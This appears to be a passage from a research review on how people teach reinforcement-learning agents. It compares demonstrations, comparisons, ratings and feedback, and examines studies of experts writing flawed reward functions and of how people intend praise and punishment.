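For the skills with a goal, 16 of the 34 students succeeded with whole trajectories, 9 succeeded partly and 9 failed. With keyframes, 9 succeeded, 14 succeeded partly and 11 failed. The difference of seven full successes could be due to chance, and Akgun and colleagues report no significance test for it. For gestures, however, two experts in computer animation gave higher ratings to those taught with keyframes than to those taught with whole trajectories. The difference was significant on only one of their three scales. A student who moves a seven-jointed arm through a whole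 salute adds jerks and wobbles that keyframes leave out.

The students rated both methods highly for comfort, naturalness, ease and enjoyment, with no significant difference on any of the four. Those who needed several demonstrations felt more comfortable with keyframes, which may mean that keyframes help most when a skill is hard to teach.

Students took 19 seconds on average to demonstrate a whole trajectory and 34 seconds to give a set of keyframes, even though keyframes are the sparser input. They gave about seven keyframes per demonstration, so if each spoken command took a second, the commands account for nearly half the difference, and a button would be quicker. Students also spent some of the time thinking about where the next keyframe should go.

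The 19 seconds don't include rehearsal, however. Students could practice moving the arm before recording, and they did this much more for whole trajectories because they couldn't pause or correct themselves once recording had started. They barely moved the arm in 17 of the practice sessions for keyframes, compared with only 4 of those for trajectories.

Many students forgot to record keyframes for getting round obstacles. They recorded the positions that mattered for the goal, and the robot then hit something on its way between them. This omission would do less harm in reinforcement learning, where an agent with subgoals learns by trial and error how to move between them. It would learn to avoid the obstacle, provided the task's own reward penalises collisions. Akgun and colleagues' robot only imitated, so it could not work out the missing movements itself.

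The comparison may also make subgoals look harder than they are, because students had to record each keyframe by pushing the arm into position, which is most of the physical work of a demonstration. Typing a subgoal such as "grasp the box" avoids that work, although a programmer then has to translate the sentence.

Akgun and colleagues expected whole trajectories to cause a higher mental workload but did not measure it. Okudo and Yamada's assumption nine years later was therefore still unconfirmed, and the students' ratings do not clearly support it.

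In two further conditions, 22 of the students edited keyframes. Ten succeeded when they started from their own demonstration, and 14 when they started from a ready-made skill that was slightly wrong, for example one that missed its target by a few centimetres. Twelve said the ready-made skill made teaching easier, and five said it made teaching harder. These conditions always came last, so practice explains some of the improvement. Still, Koppol and colleagues group corrections with marking, and Akgun and colleagues' students coped well with corrections, so the poor result for marking may not apply to the whole group.

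### Replacing demonstrations with comparisons

One demonstration usually gives a program more information than one comparison, so a fair test of the two has to account for the difference. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, did this by setting the amounts in advance. Their participants taught a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They gave one system five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and gave the other one demonstration and answers to 15 questions about which of two movements was better. A simulated teacher did about equally well with either set of inputs.

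The program inferred a reward function from each participant's input and trained the robot on it in simulation. Participants then watched the real robot perform in a changed set-up. They judged that the robot trained on the mixture had better learned what they wanted, and they preferred to use that system.

People in this experiment were happier when 15 comparisons replaced four of their five demonstrations. Nobody gave comparisons alone, so the experiment can't show that comparisons are easier than demonstrations. Participants also answered the question about ease after seeing what the robot had learned, and a robot that does well may make the teaching seem easier in hindsight.

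In Palan and colleagues' simulations, a single demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the program learned the reward as accurately as it did from 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar lander and 20 on the robot arm. On the arm, however, starting with three demonstrations led to worse results than starting with one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations for it.

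*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons on the assumption that they take less effort than extra demonstrations. To check this, the paper sets the NASA-TLX workload scores of its 12 participants against those of 12 people in an earlier experiment, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm. There was no sign that comparisons were mentally harder.

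The difference in physical demand is large, though unsurprising. The result for mental demand is weaker evidence, because the two groups took part in separate experiments and people use rating scales differently. With 12 people in each group, a moderate difference in mental demand could easily go undetected.

### Ratings and comparisons

In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured effort and learning with the same 20 participants, who taught simulated bodies to run, swim or do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes rating single video clips as good or bad, and 30 minutes choosing the better clip in a pair. The clips lasted one or two seconds. The researchers trained a separate agent on each half hour of input.

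Participants gave 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. They found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, and felt they did the task better with ratings, yet they liked the two equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more of a challenge. Similarly, in Koppol and colleagues' lander experiment, people found thumbs feedback easier than choosing but ranked choosing higher.

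Participants gave fewer answers per minute when comparing because each comparison involved two clips. At 8.7 comparisons a minute, they watched more than 17 clips, against 14 when they gave ratings, so they spent less time on each clip when comparing. But a comparison and a two-way rating each carry at most one bit of information, so for a program that learns from the answers, the relevant measure of speed is answers per minute.

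The running and swimming agents learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better. Each task had only seven participants, so one bad result changes the average a lot. One person's ratings for the runner produced an agent that ended with a reward below −10, while most of the others ended above 20. White and colleagues also show the average for the best three participants on each task, and ratings consistently did better than comparisons on that measure. This is weak evidence, however, because those participants were selected after the results were known.

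The user study limited ratings to two classes, good and bad. In a separate test, one of the researchers used two to eight classes, and the agent learned best with three to seven. More classes might therefore have helped the participants' agents too, but with extra effort that the study didn't measure.

At 8.7 comparisons a minute, the 10 to 25 questions that Palan and colleagues' first demonstration saved would take roughly one to three minutes to answer. A demonstration would be worth giving if the person could learn the controls and finish faster than that. The case for a demonstration is stronger with longer clips.

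In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) let people choose how many rating classes to use. Eight participants gave 100 ratings on one or both of two simulated robot tasks, using between 4 and 12 classes. Their average NASA-TLX workload score was 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Part of the workload | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 |
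| Physical demand | 1.57 |
| Feeling hurried | 1.71 |
| Effort | 2.29 |
| Feeling insecure | 1.29 |
| Success (higher is better) | 4.86 |

The average of 2.05 includes participants' rating of their own success, reversed so that a higher score means less success. At 3.14, this is the largest of the six parts. Participants doubted that they were rating well more than they found rating hard. They had only short clips of a simulated robot to judge from and no right answers to check against.

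These people gave only ratings, so the score can't be compared with one for another form of input. Kharyal and colleagues present it as evidence that ratings are feasible as input, which is reasonable. They rely on White and colleagues for the further claim that ratings take less effort than comparisons. They also cite Akgun and colleagues to argue that demonstrations can be time-consuming and difficult, although the students in that study needed 19 seconds per trajectory and rated the method highly for ease.

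Kharyal and colleagues trained agents on the ratings, using both their own method of turning ratings into reward and White and colleagues' older one. The new method uses only the order of the classes, while the older one also pulls the predicted returns of all trajectories in a class towards the same value. On both tasks, agents trained with the new method learned significantly faster and reached higher returns. Both methods used the same ratings, so the improvement came from the program and took no extra effort from the people.

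Kharyal and colleagues also report a review of preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024. Researchers had tested fewer than half of these methods on people other than themselves.

### Advice and criticism

A person can tell an agent what to do next or judge what it has already done. Feigh and Krening, in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, compared the two in a study of 24 people with little or no experience of machine learning. The participants spoke to agents in a simple grid game with a radioactive pit. They trained one agent with advice, such as "move left", and another with criticism, such as "no, don't do that", for as long as they wanted.

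Participants found giving advice less frustrating than giving criticism, and thought the agent that took advice was more intelligent. Several explained why. One felt powerless when criticising, because nothing they said could stop the agent from jumping into the pit. Another didn't understand what the agent did with the criticism.

These reasons are partly about the agents, not just the form of input. The two agents used different learning algorithms, and the one that took advice acted on it at once. People might be just as annoyed by an agent that ignored their advice.

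A second experiment by Feigh and Krening supports this. Another 24 people gave the same four commands (left, right, up and down) to four versions of one agent. The first followed each command for one step and the second for five. The third obeyed or ignored commands at random, and the fourth waited two seconds before obeying. People found the five-step version the least frustrating and the delayed version the most. Some of the advantage of advice in the first experiment may therefore have come from the agent visibly obeying.

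The five-step agent also earned more reward than the random and delayed versions, in less time and with fewer commands. This could be because less frustrated people teach better, as Cui and colleagues' account of workload would predict, but an agent that acts two seconds late in a grid full of hazards would do worse with any teacher. Separating the two explanations would require varying the teacher's frustration without changing how the agent uses the commands.

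### Effort within one form

How a program picks its questions can also affect how easy people find them to answer. *CRED* (2026) describes a method for choosing which pairs of trajectories to show people. In its user study, participants always picked the better of two trajectories, but the median NASA-TLX workload score was 1.83 with pairs chosen by this method, and 2.33 and 2.67 with pairs chosen by two other methods.

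On the running task in White and colleagues' study, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the clips in many pairs looked almost the same. When people in a study find comparisons tiring, the cause may therefore be badly chosen pairs.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compares three ways to tell an assistive robot for people with paralysis how to behave. Participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences by questionnaire, by pairwise comparison, or in their own words. Using their own words was less taxing than pairwise comparison on every part of the NASA-TLX workload scale. It took about two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants found it less mentally and physically demanding and felt they had done better.

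Participants wrote or said between 4 and 226 words. The task may have felt undemanding because they could stop when they had nothing more to say. However, this also means that a program must turn very uneven input into a robot's behaviour.

### The comparisons side by side

None of these studies asked anyone to score states for a potential function, and only Akgun and colleagues tested anything close to subgoals. In the last column, "yes" means the researchers trained a robot or program on people's input, or measured the accuracy of the reward function it learned.

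| Study | Forms compared | Measure of ease | Which was easier | Did they test learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koppol and colleagues | Showing, thumbs, choosing, marking | Rated effort, reaction time, answer time, confidence | Showing and thumbs; marking was hardest | No |
| Akgun and colleagues | Keyframes, whole trajectories | Ratings of ease and comfort, time | No clear difference in ratings; trajectories were quicker | Yes, by imitation |
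| Palan and colleagues | Five demonstrations; one demonstration and 15 comparisons | Ratings after seeing the trained robot | People preferred the mixture | Yes |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | Comparisons, moving a robot's arm | NASA-TLX, separate groups | Comparisons physically; no mental difference found | Only for comparisons |
| White and colleagues | Good-or-bad ratings, comparisons | Questionnaire, answers per minute | Ratings | Yes |
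| Kharyal and colleagues | Ratings only | NASA-TLX | Low workload, but no second form | Yes |
| Feigh and Krening | Advice, criticism | Rated frustration | Advice | Yes, with different algorithms |
| *CRED* | Three ways of choosing pairs to compare | NASA-TLX | Pairs chosen by the new method | Yes |
| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* | Questionnaire, comparisons, own words | NASA-TLX, time | Own words, though the questionnaire was quicker | Not in this comparison |

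## Studies of programmers and researchers writing reward functions

The people in those comparisons did not have to write code, but a programmer can build what they know about a task directly into the agent's learning. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, tested three ways of doing this with 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers.

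With shaping, the programmer writes a function that gives extra reward after each step. With grouping, they write one that treats several states as a single state, so what the agent learns in one applies to all. Rosenfeld and colleagues devised the third way, a similarity function that takes two state-action pairs and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how alike they are. Whenever the agent updates its estimate for one pair, it also updates the estimates for similar pairs, in proportion to their similarity. In the corridor, a programmer might rate "right in cell 1" and "right in cell 2" as 0.5 alike, so each update to one would move the other by half as much.

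The students had taken an advanced AI course but had little practical experience with reinforcement learning. They had 45 minutes for each method, with a week between sessions, and used the methods in varying orders. They aimed to beat plain Q-learning.

Sixteen students worked on a simple soccer game. The researchers had already supplied shaping for it, so these students wrote only groupings and similarity functions. The other 32 students also wrote shaping functions. Sixteen of them worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey around a 20-by-20 grid, and 16 worked on the video game Super Mario Bros.

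| Task and measure | Shaping | Grouping | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit: students who beat plain Q-learning during training | 15 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Pursuit: average steps to catch the prey during training (plain Q-learning: 144) | 45 | 132 | 110 |
| Pursuit: mental demand on the NASA-TLX | 44 | 60 | 71 |
| Pursuit: how well the method suits the task (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
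| Mario: students who beat plain Q-learning, during training or at the end | 5 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Mario: frustration on the NASA-TLX | 56 | 54 | 41 |
| Mario: how well the method suits the task (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The published average for grouping in Pursuit, 132 steps, is probably too favourable because it presumably leaves out the flawed agents. Rosenfeld and colleagues count five of the grouped agents as flawed and report that flawed agents did between 4 and 120 times worse than plain Q-learning. Five agents that each needed at least 576 steps would alone bring the average over 16 students to at least 180.

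### Was shaping the most natural method?

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that shaping was the most natural method for most programmers. The results in Pursuit support this, but the students' ratings only partly support it. The students rated shaping as the least mentally demanding method, but they found grouping just as simple and suitable, even though most of their grouped agents learned more slowly than an agent with no help.

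In Mario, the students' sense of which method suited the task was a poor guide to what worked. They rated shaping least suitable and preferred similarity functions, but similarity functions helped only 3 of the 16 students, and none of the three methods beat plain Q-learning on average.

Shaping did well in Pursuit because one simple idea was enough. Fourteen of the 16 students rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey and discouraged other moves. The equivalent in Mario is to reward moving right, but this leads him into enemies and gaps. Testing an idea also took up to half a minute in Mario but only a few seconds in Pursuit, so the students spent a few of their 45 minutes waiting for results. Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly blame the time limit for shaping's weaker results in Mario.

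The three experts had no time limit, and each worked on one task. The soccer expert needed about 30 minutes per method and the Pursuit expert about three hours. The Mario expert spent about two hours on shaping and two and a half on similarity. All their agents beat plain Q-learning. The extra time may not have helped much with shaping. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen shaping functions, and the first was the best. The Mario expert's best was the first or second. By contrast, both experts kept improving their similarity functions by adding to them.

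Combining a student's shaping and similarity functions in Pursuit cut the average during training from 45 steps to 37, but agents using both ended up slightly slower than those using shaping alone.

### Bonuses or potentials?

The finding that shaping comes naturally may not conflict with Okudo and Yamada's view that potential functions are unintuitive. The 32 students only had to write a shaping function, and Rosenfeld and colleagues don't mention requiring it to be a difference of potentials. Most students said which moves were good or bad, without scoring any states.

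This kind of bonus doesn't have the guarantee of the shaping theorem, but it can come close. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets 0.5 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. Pacing between cells 1 and 2 then returns 0.5/(1 + 0.9), or 0.26, compared with 2.17 for walking to the goal. Without the penalty for steps left, pacing returned 2.63. The penalty doesn't quite cancel the bonus, because it comes a step later and is discounted more, but it removes most of the incentive to pace.

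The Pursuit expert's bonus was even safer, at plus or minus 10⁻²². Catching the prey is worth 1, so a bonus this small could not make pacing worthwhile. It probably broke ties. If all the estimates start out equal, even a tiny bonus decides which action looks best, and it stops mattering once the agent has learned from catching the prey.

The two claims are therefore compatible. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied programmers who could add any bonus, in a task where the state already contained the distances to the prey. A potential, such as minus the distance, would also have been easy to write there. In Mario, where no simple formula measures progress, most of the students failed even though they could add any bonus.

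### Writing the whole reward function

In these tasks, the agent already had a reward for winning or catching the prey, and the students only added to it. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues had 30 people write the entire reward function. Seventeen were doctoral students, and the rest ranged from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher. Each had worked on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

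The task was Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Eating works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

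The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The second column of the table gives the rewards that match the score. The other columns show the rewards that two participants, P25 and P23, wrote.

| State | Matches the score | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
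| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each participant's final reward function and checked whether it scored as well as a policy optimized directly for the task score. Of the 30 functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward function that did not encode the task in every layout.

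### Why P25's agent keeps drinking

P25 reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. The four reward values follow this ranking.

Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance in the 4-by-4 grid, and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty. Without discounting, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way. It can then eat for 10 steps on average, the last of which leaves it thirsty, and earns 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65. It loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. Over the whole 28-step trip, it earns 2.35. If it had stayed at the water and kept drinking, it would have earned 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

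Most trips would go worse than this one, because the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking 9 steps without getting thirsty. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat.

The ranking alone did not cause this. With rewards of −0.1, 0.05, −0.05 and 1, which keep P25's order, the same trip would earn 8.5, compared with 1.4 for drinking. Even counting the trips that thirst cuts short, the agent would earn about 0.18 per step by going for food and 0.05 by drinking. A ranking doesn't determine how far apart the numbers should be, which depends on how long the agent spends in each state.

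P23 recognized this problem while working, remarking that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the function that Booth and colleagues report for P23 gives 0.5 for that state. Whether this function works depends on how far away the food is. When the food is 9 steps away, a successful trip earns 13.55 and drinking for as long earns 14. When it is 3 steps away, a successful trip takes 16 steps and earns 10.85, while drinking for as long earns 8.

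Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants, like P25, chose rewards by weighing how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that how often the agent visits a state matters. They note that Knox and Stone had earlier found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who gave an agent feedback.

Participants could train agents and watch them, but this did not reliably expose the mistake. The program picked a new layout for each agent, and in 4 of the 12 layouts the food and water are in opposite corners. A participant who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing such a layout. In these layouts, agents scored low partly because they had to walk so far, so it was harder to tell whether the reward function was also at fault.

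Nearly all the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the score alone. Booth and colleagues take this as a sign that experts are drawn to shaping even when they don't need it. But participants also had a financial reason to shape, since faster learning could raise an agent's total score over the whole of training, and the ten participants with the highest totals received a $10 bonus.

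### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

The participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Half changed their rewards at least once because they spotted a specific error, but others guessed. P28 chose one of the four numbers as "some arbitrary small value".

This way of working can produce a reward function that suits one algorithm and fails with others, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They studied the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every function each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted the final function as overfitted if a discarded one clearly beat it with any of the three. Fifteen participants (68%) had overfitted by this measure.

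In one of the worst cases, an agent trained with the DDQN algorithm was free of hunger for about 28 steps per episode with a function P20 had discarded, but for only 0.2 with P20's final choice. The 68% depends on a lenient test, though, because a discarded function had to beat the final choice by only 4 steps per episode, averaged over 10 training runs, with just one of the three algorithms.

Chance alone can produce differences much larger than Booth and colleagues' threshold. In another of their experiments, one reward function gave DDQN agents about 46 steps per episode over 10 runs, but only 28 when they repeated the test with 30 new runs. They had picked this function because its first results were extreme, so some drop was expected, but this one was more than four times their threshold. In an appendix, they average each function's results over all three algorithms before comparing.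 By that measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting without human participants. They took 5,196 reward functions, each a set of four rewards, trained Q-learning agents on each and ranked the functions by score. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, which means that two reward functions kept the same order only about 53% of the time. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves an estimate, gave a tau of 0.11.

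In an extreme case, with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0.1 (in the order of the table), the agent was free of hunger for 47 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.8, but for only 6 when it was 0.99. This result is reliable because it comes from 1,000 further runs with each setting.

The low correlations are harder to interpret. Ten runs per function leave a lot of noise, so even two rankings made with identical settings would not agree perfectly. Changing the discount factor also changes both which policy is best and how fast the agent learns. At 0.5, a meal 9 steps away is worth only 0.2% of its undiscounted value, so a reward function may no longer encode the task.

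One function performed much more consistently than the rest. It gives 0.5 whenever the agent isn't hungry and −0.05 whenever it is, regardless of thirst, so it is the score on a different scale. It had the best results with a discount factor of 0.99. In the repeat runs, it also beat the original winner at 0.8 (54 steps per episode against 44) and about equalled the winner at 0.5. With two of the neural-network algorithms, the best of the 107 functions tested was the unscaled score, 1 for not hungry and 0 for hungry. These results suggest that rewarding the outcome itself is a sensible default when the agent can learn from it, although other functions did better at a higher learning rate.

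Booth and colleagues recommend that researchers define two reward functions, one to state the task and one to help the agent learn, and treat the second as a setting of the algorithm. This also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer. If researchers tune a reward function with one algorithm and then use it to test another, the second algorithm may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Potential-based shaping already separates the task reward from the reward that helps the agent learn.

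### Trial and error in ordinary practice

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two universities who had all designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Fifteen had started from a function someone else had written, and only ten had started by specifying a performance objective.

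Eighteen respondents judged their reward function by watching the trained agent. This is a reasonable check, but it tests the reward function and the algorithm together. When an agent stopped improving at a poor level, 13 respondents changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings (some did both). Seven caught an agent exploiting a loophole and then closed it.

A sample of 24 is small, but published research shows the same habit. Booth and colleagues report that a 2021 review by Knox and colleagues looked at publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and found that every one reported designing its reward by trial and error. Most driving faults are harder to see than an agent that never leaves the water. For example, a car that takes slightly too many risks might look fine in every test drive its designers watch.

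### Treating a written reward function as evidence

If even experts write faulty reward functions, a program could treat the function as evidence of what its writer wanted instead of following it exactly, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed. The program assumes that the writer chose a function that leads to good behaviour in the training environments they had in mind. It then calculates how likely each candidate for the intended reward is, using the formula that Jeon, Milli and Dragan later applied to every kind of input, with the written function as the person's choice.

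In a simplified version of their example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. The function gives 0 for each cell of dirt and −1 for each cell of grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so it also gets 0. Suppose two candidates for the intended reward start out equally likely, one giving 0 for each cell of lava and the other giving −10. The training map contains no lava, so the route produced by the written function earns the same reward under both candidates, and they remain equally likely. But a candidate that favours grass over dirt becomes less likely, because someone who wanted the robot on grass would probably not have written a function that keeps it on dirt.

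Later, the robot can cross two cells of lava or take a detour over three cells of grass. Under the written function, the penalty is 0 for crossing the lava and 3 for the detour, so the robot drives into the lava. When the robot averages over both candidate functions, the penalty for crossing the lava is 10, and it takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make their robot give extra weight to the worse possibilities when it plans. They report that this did substantially better than following written rewards literally.

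Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since many of their participants wrote functions that were valid only in some layouts. The approach fits 11 of the 16 faulty functions, which worked with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. A program told that the writer had the easier layouts in mind could treat the function as unreliable in the others. The remaining five functions failed even in the easier layouts. For these, the method's main assumption is wrong, and the program would treat constant drinking as evidence that the writer wanted it. To avoid this, it would need a model of the mistakes people typically make, such as ranking states without adding up rewards.

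A designer normally has to find a single reward function that works in all environments, and fixing it for one may break it for another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) proposes a method in which the designer writes a separate function for each environment, and a program infers a common reward that explains them all. In tests with people, using a grid world and a seven-joint robot arm, the method was faster and easier to use than the usual one and led to better solutions. It worked best when the design problem could be split into simpler parts.

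Hungry Thirsty is easy to split into layouts, and a designer who had to write a reward function for the layout with opposite corners would at least have to consider that case. But a designer who ranks states as P25 did might well write the same four numbers for every layout, and the program would then have no differences between the functions to learn from.

### Checking a reward function before training

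A person who can't tell whether the numbers in a reward function are right may still know which of two episodes is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) use this in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* to test a reward function without training an agent. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, and a program ranks the same trajectories by their returns under the reward function. The program then compares the two rankings with a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, and the result is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

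In one example, a reward function for a car gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and this driving style form six pairs. The function's ranking agrees with most people's on five pairs and disagrees on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

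The same check would catch P25's mistake. Anyone who knows the task would rank an episode with regular meals above one spent drinking, but P25's function gives the drinking episode the higher return when the food is far away. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that two harmless changes to the reward, multiplying it by a positive number and adding potential-based shaping, leave the coefficient unchanged, provided that the trajectories in each comparison start from the same distribution of states.

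They tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 episodes and then repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. They saw only the functions in one condition, the functions and their coefficients in another, and a chart of the two rankings as well in a third.

| Measure | Functions only | With coefficient | With coefficient and chart |
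|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the function that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 11 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the reduction in time was not. Without the coefficient, just over half the participants did no better than chance. Three participants chose correctly every time without the coefficient, and they were slower when they had the chart.

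Part of the gain in accuracy follows from the study's design. Muslimani and colleagues produced the ranking from the task's score rather than from a human expert's judgement, and they used the same score to decide which reward function trained better agents. A participant could do well by picking the function with the higher coefficient, without understanding either function. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and might leave out kinds of behaviour that matter.

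The participants also chose between finished reward functions, which is easier than writing one, and Muslimani and colleagues leave writing to future work. P25 could have learned from a low coefficient that something was wrong, but not which of the four numbers to change. The times in the table exclude ranking the 12 episodes, which an expert would have to do before anyone could use the coefficient.

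## Behavioural experiments: what people mean by praise, punishment and comparisons

A programmer who writes a reward function usually knows that the agent will add up the rewards, even if they forget this when choosing the numbers. A person who presses a button to praise an agent may not know this, and might mean "that was right", "you're improving" or "now pick up the bowl".

In the technical sense, a reward follows a fixed rule, so the same action in the same state earns the same reward on average, however often the agent has taken it. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. A person's feedback, however, can depend on what the agent did earlier or on what the person hopes it will do next, and people who praise an agent do not want it to maximise praise.

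If feedback were the agent's only reward in the corridor, and a person gave 1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, the agent could gain 0.5 every time it stepped right and then back left. A similar loop kept Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle riding in circles.

### Praise for what the agent should do next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. Players could drag the mouse at any time to send her a number between −1 and 1, and could click on an object first to show that the message was about that object. The instructions described the messages as feedback and told players that they could not give Sophie commands.

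Many players tried to give commands anyway. If object messages were feedback, they should have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but for eight players, fewer than half of the messages did. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or baking tray while it was empty on the shelf. Nothing Sophie had done would be a reason to praise it then, so they presumably wanted her to pick it up.

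Q-learning can't use such a hint. If Sophie has just turned towards the shelf and a player praises the bowl, the program raises its estimate of the value of turning but learns nothing about picking up the bowl. Players noticed that object messages had no special effect, and many stopped sending them.

On average, 69.8% of players' rewards were positive. Most players gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so her improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Some players said they thought she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that players gave up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

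The researchers had expected players to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. Instead, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because players saw that their feedback was working. A fixed reward function would not change like this. Still, only one player failed to teach Sophie the task, so an agent can learn in a small kitchen even when it misreads feedback.

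One remedy is to give people a separate way to tell the agent what to do next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, modified Sophie to use this guidance. In a second user study, they found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

### Praise as a signal

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people use feedback as an incentive or as a message about which action is right. Participants taught a virtual dog to walk from the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid to its house in the top right. The left column and the top row were a path, and the other four tiles were a garden the dog had to avoid. Feedback ranged from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

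A dog that wants treats will walk round a loop forever if the feedback along it adds up to a net reward. The same feedback does no harm if the dog takes praise to mean "this step is correct", because it isn't trying to collect more praise. If people avoid creating such loops, they are probably using feedback as an incentive rather than to tell the learner which steps are correct.

| Experiment | People | What they taught | Result |
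|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 different dogs, each taking one step | 36 people gave feedback that contained a paying loop |
| 1b | 80 | The same, with new labels on the feedback scale | 71 people did so |
| 2a | 37 | One dog that improved whatever they did, with two perfect days | A six-step loop earned 0.67 on average |
| 2b | 41 | The same, with seven perfect days | The loop earned 0.19, not clearly more than 0 |
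| 3a, 3b and 3c | 540 | Virtual dogs or a virtual child that learned from the feedback | Learners that maximised feedback looped instead of finishing |

In experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues asked each person whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to being left alone. They counted a loop through the garden only if, according to that person's answers, the dog would find it worthwhile, rather than whenever the numbers on the scale added up to more than zero.

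Experiment 1b varied the feedback labels to test another objection, that people might think of a shock as an incentive and a scolding as a message. Half the participants had a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and treats), and half had one with only scolding and praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that contained a loop with net positive reward, as did 35 of 40 in the scolding and praise group.

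### What the loops can and can't prove

Some people who created a loop were not marking correct actions. Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in experiment 1a by their feedback and found 15 who marked correct actions. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. These 16 were rating places, much as most of the researchers in Booth and colleagues' study chose rewards by ranking states. Neither of the two hypotheses had predicted this. An agent that takes such praise to mean "correct step" would learn to stay on the path but have little reason to walk towards the house.

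Experiment 3 gave people a chance to notice and remove the loops. Each person spent ten "game days" training one of six learning programs. Four of the programs maximised feedback, and two used it to infer which behaviour the person wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at training the two inferring programs to reach the house.

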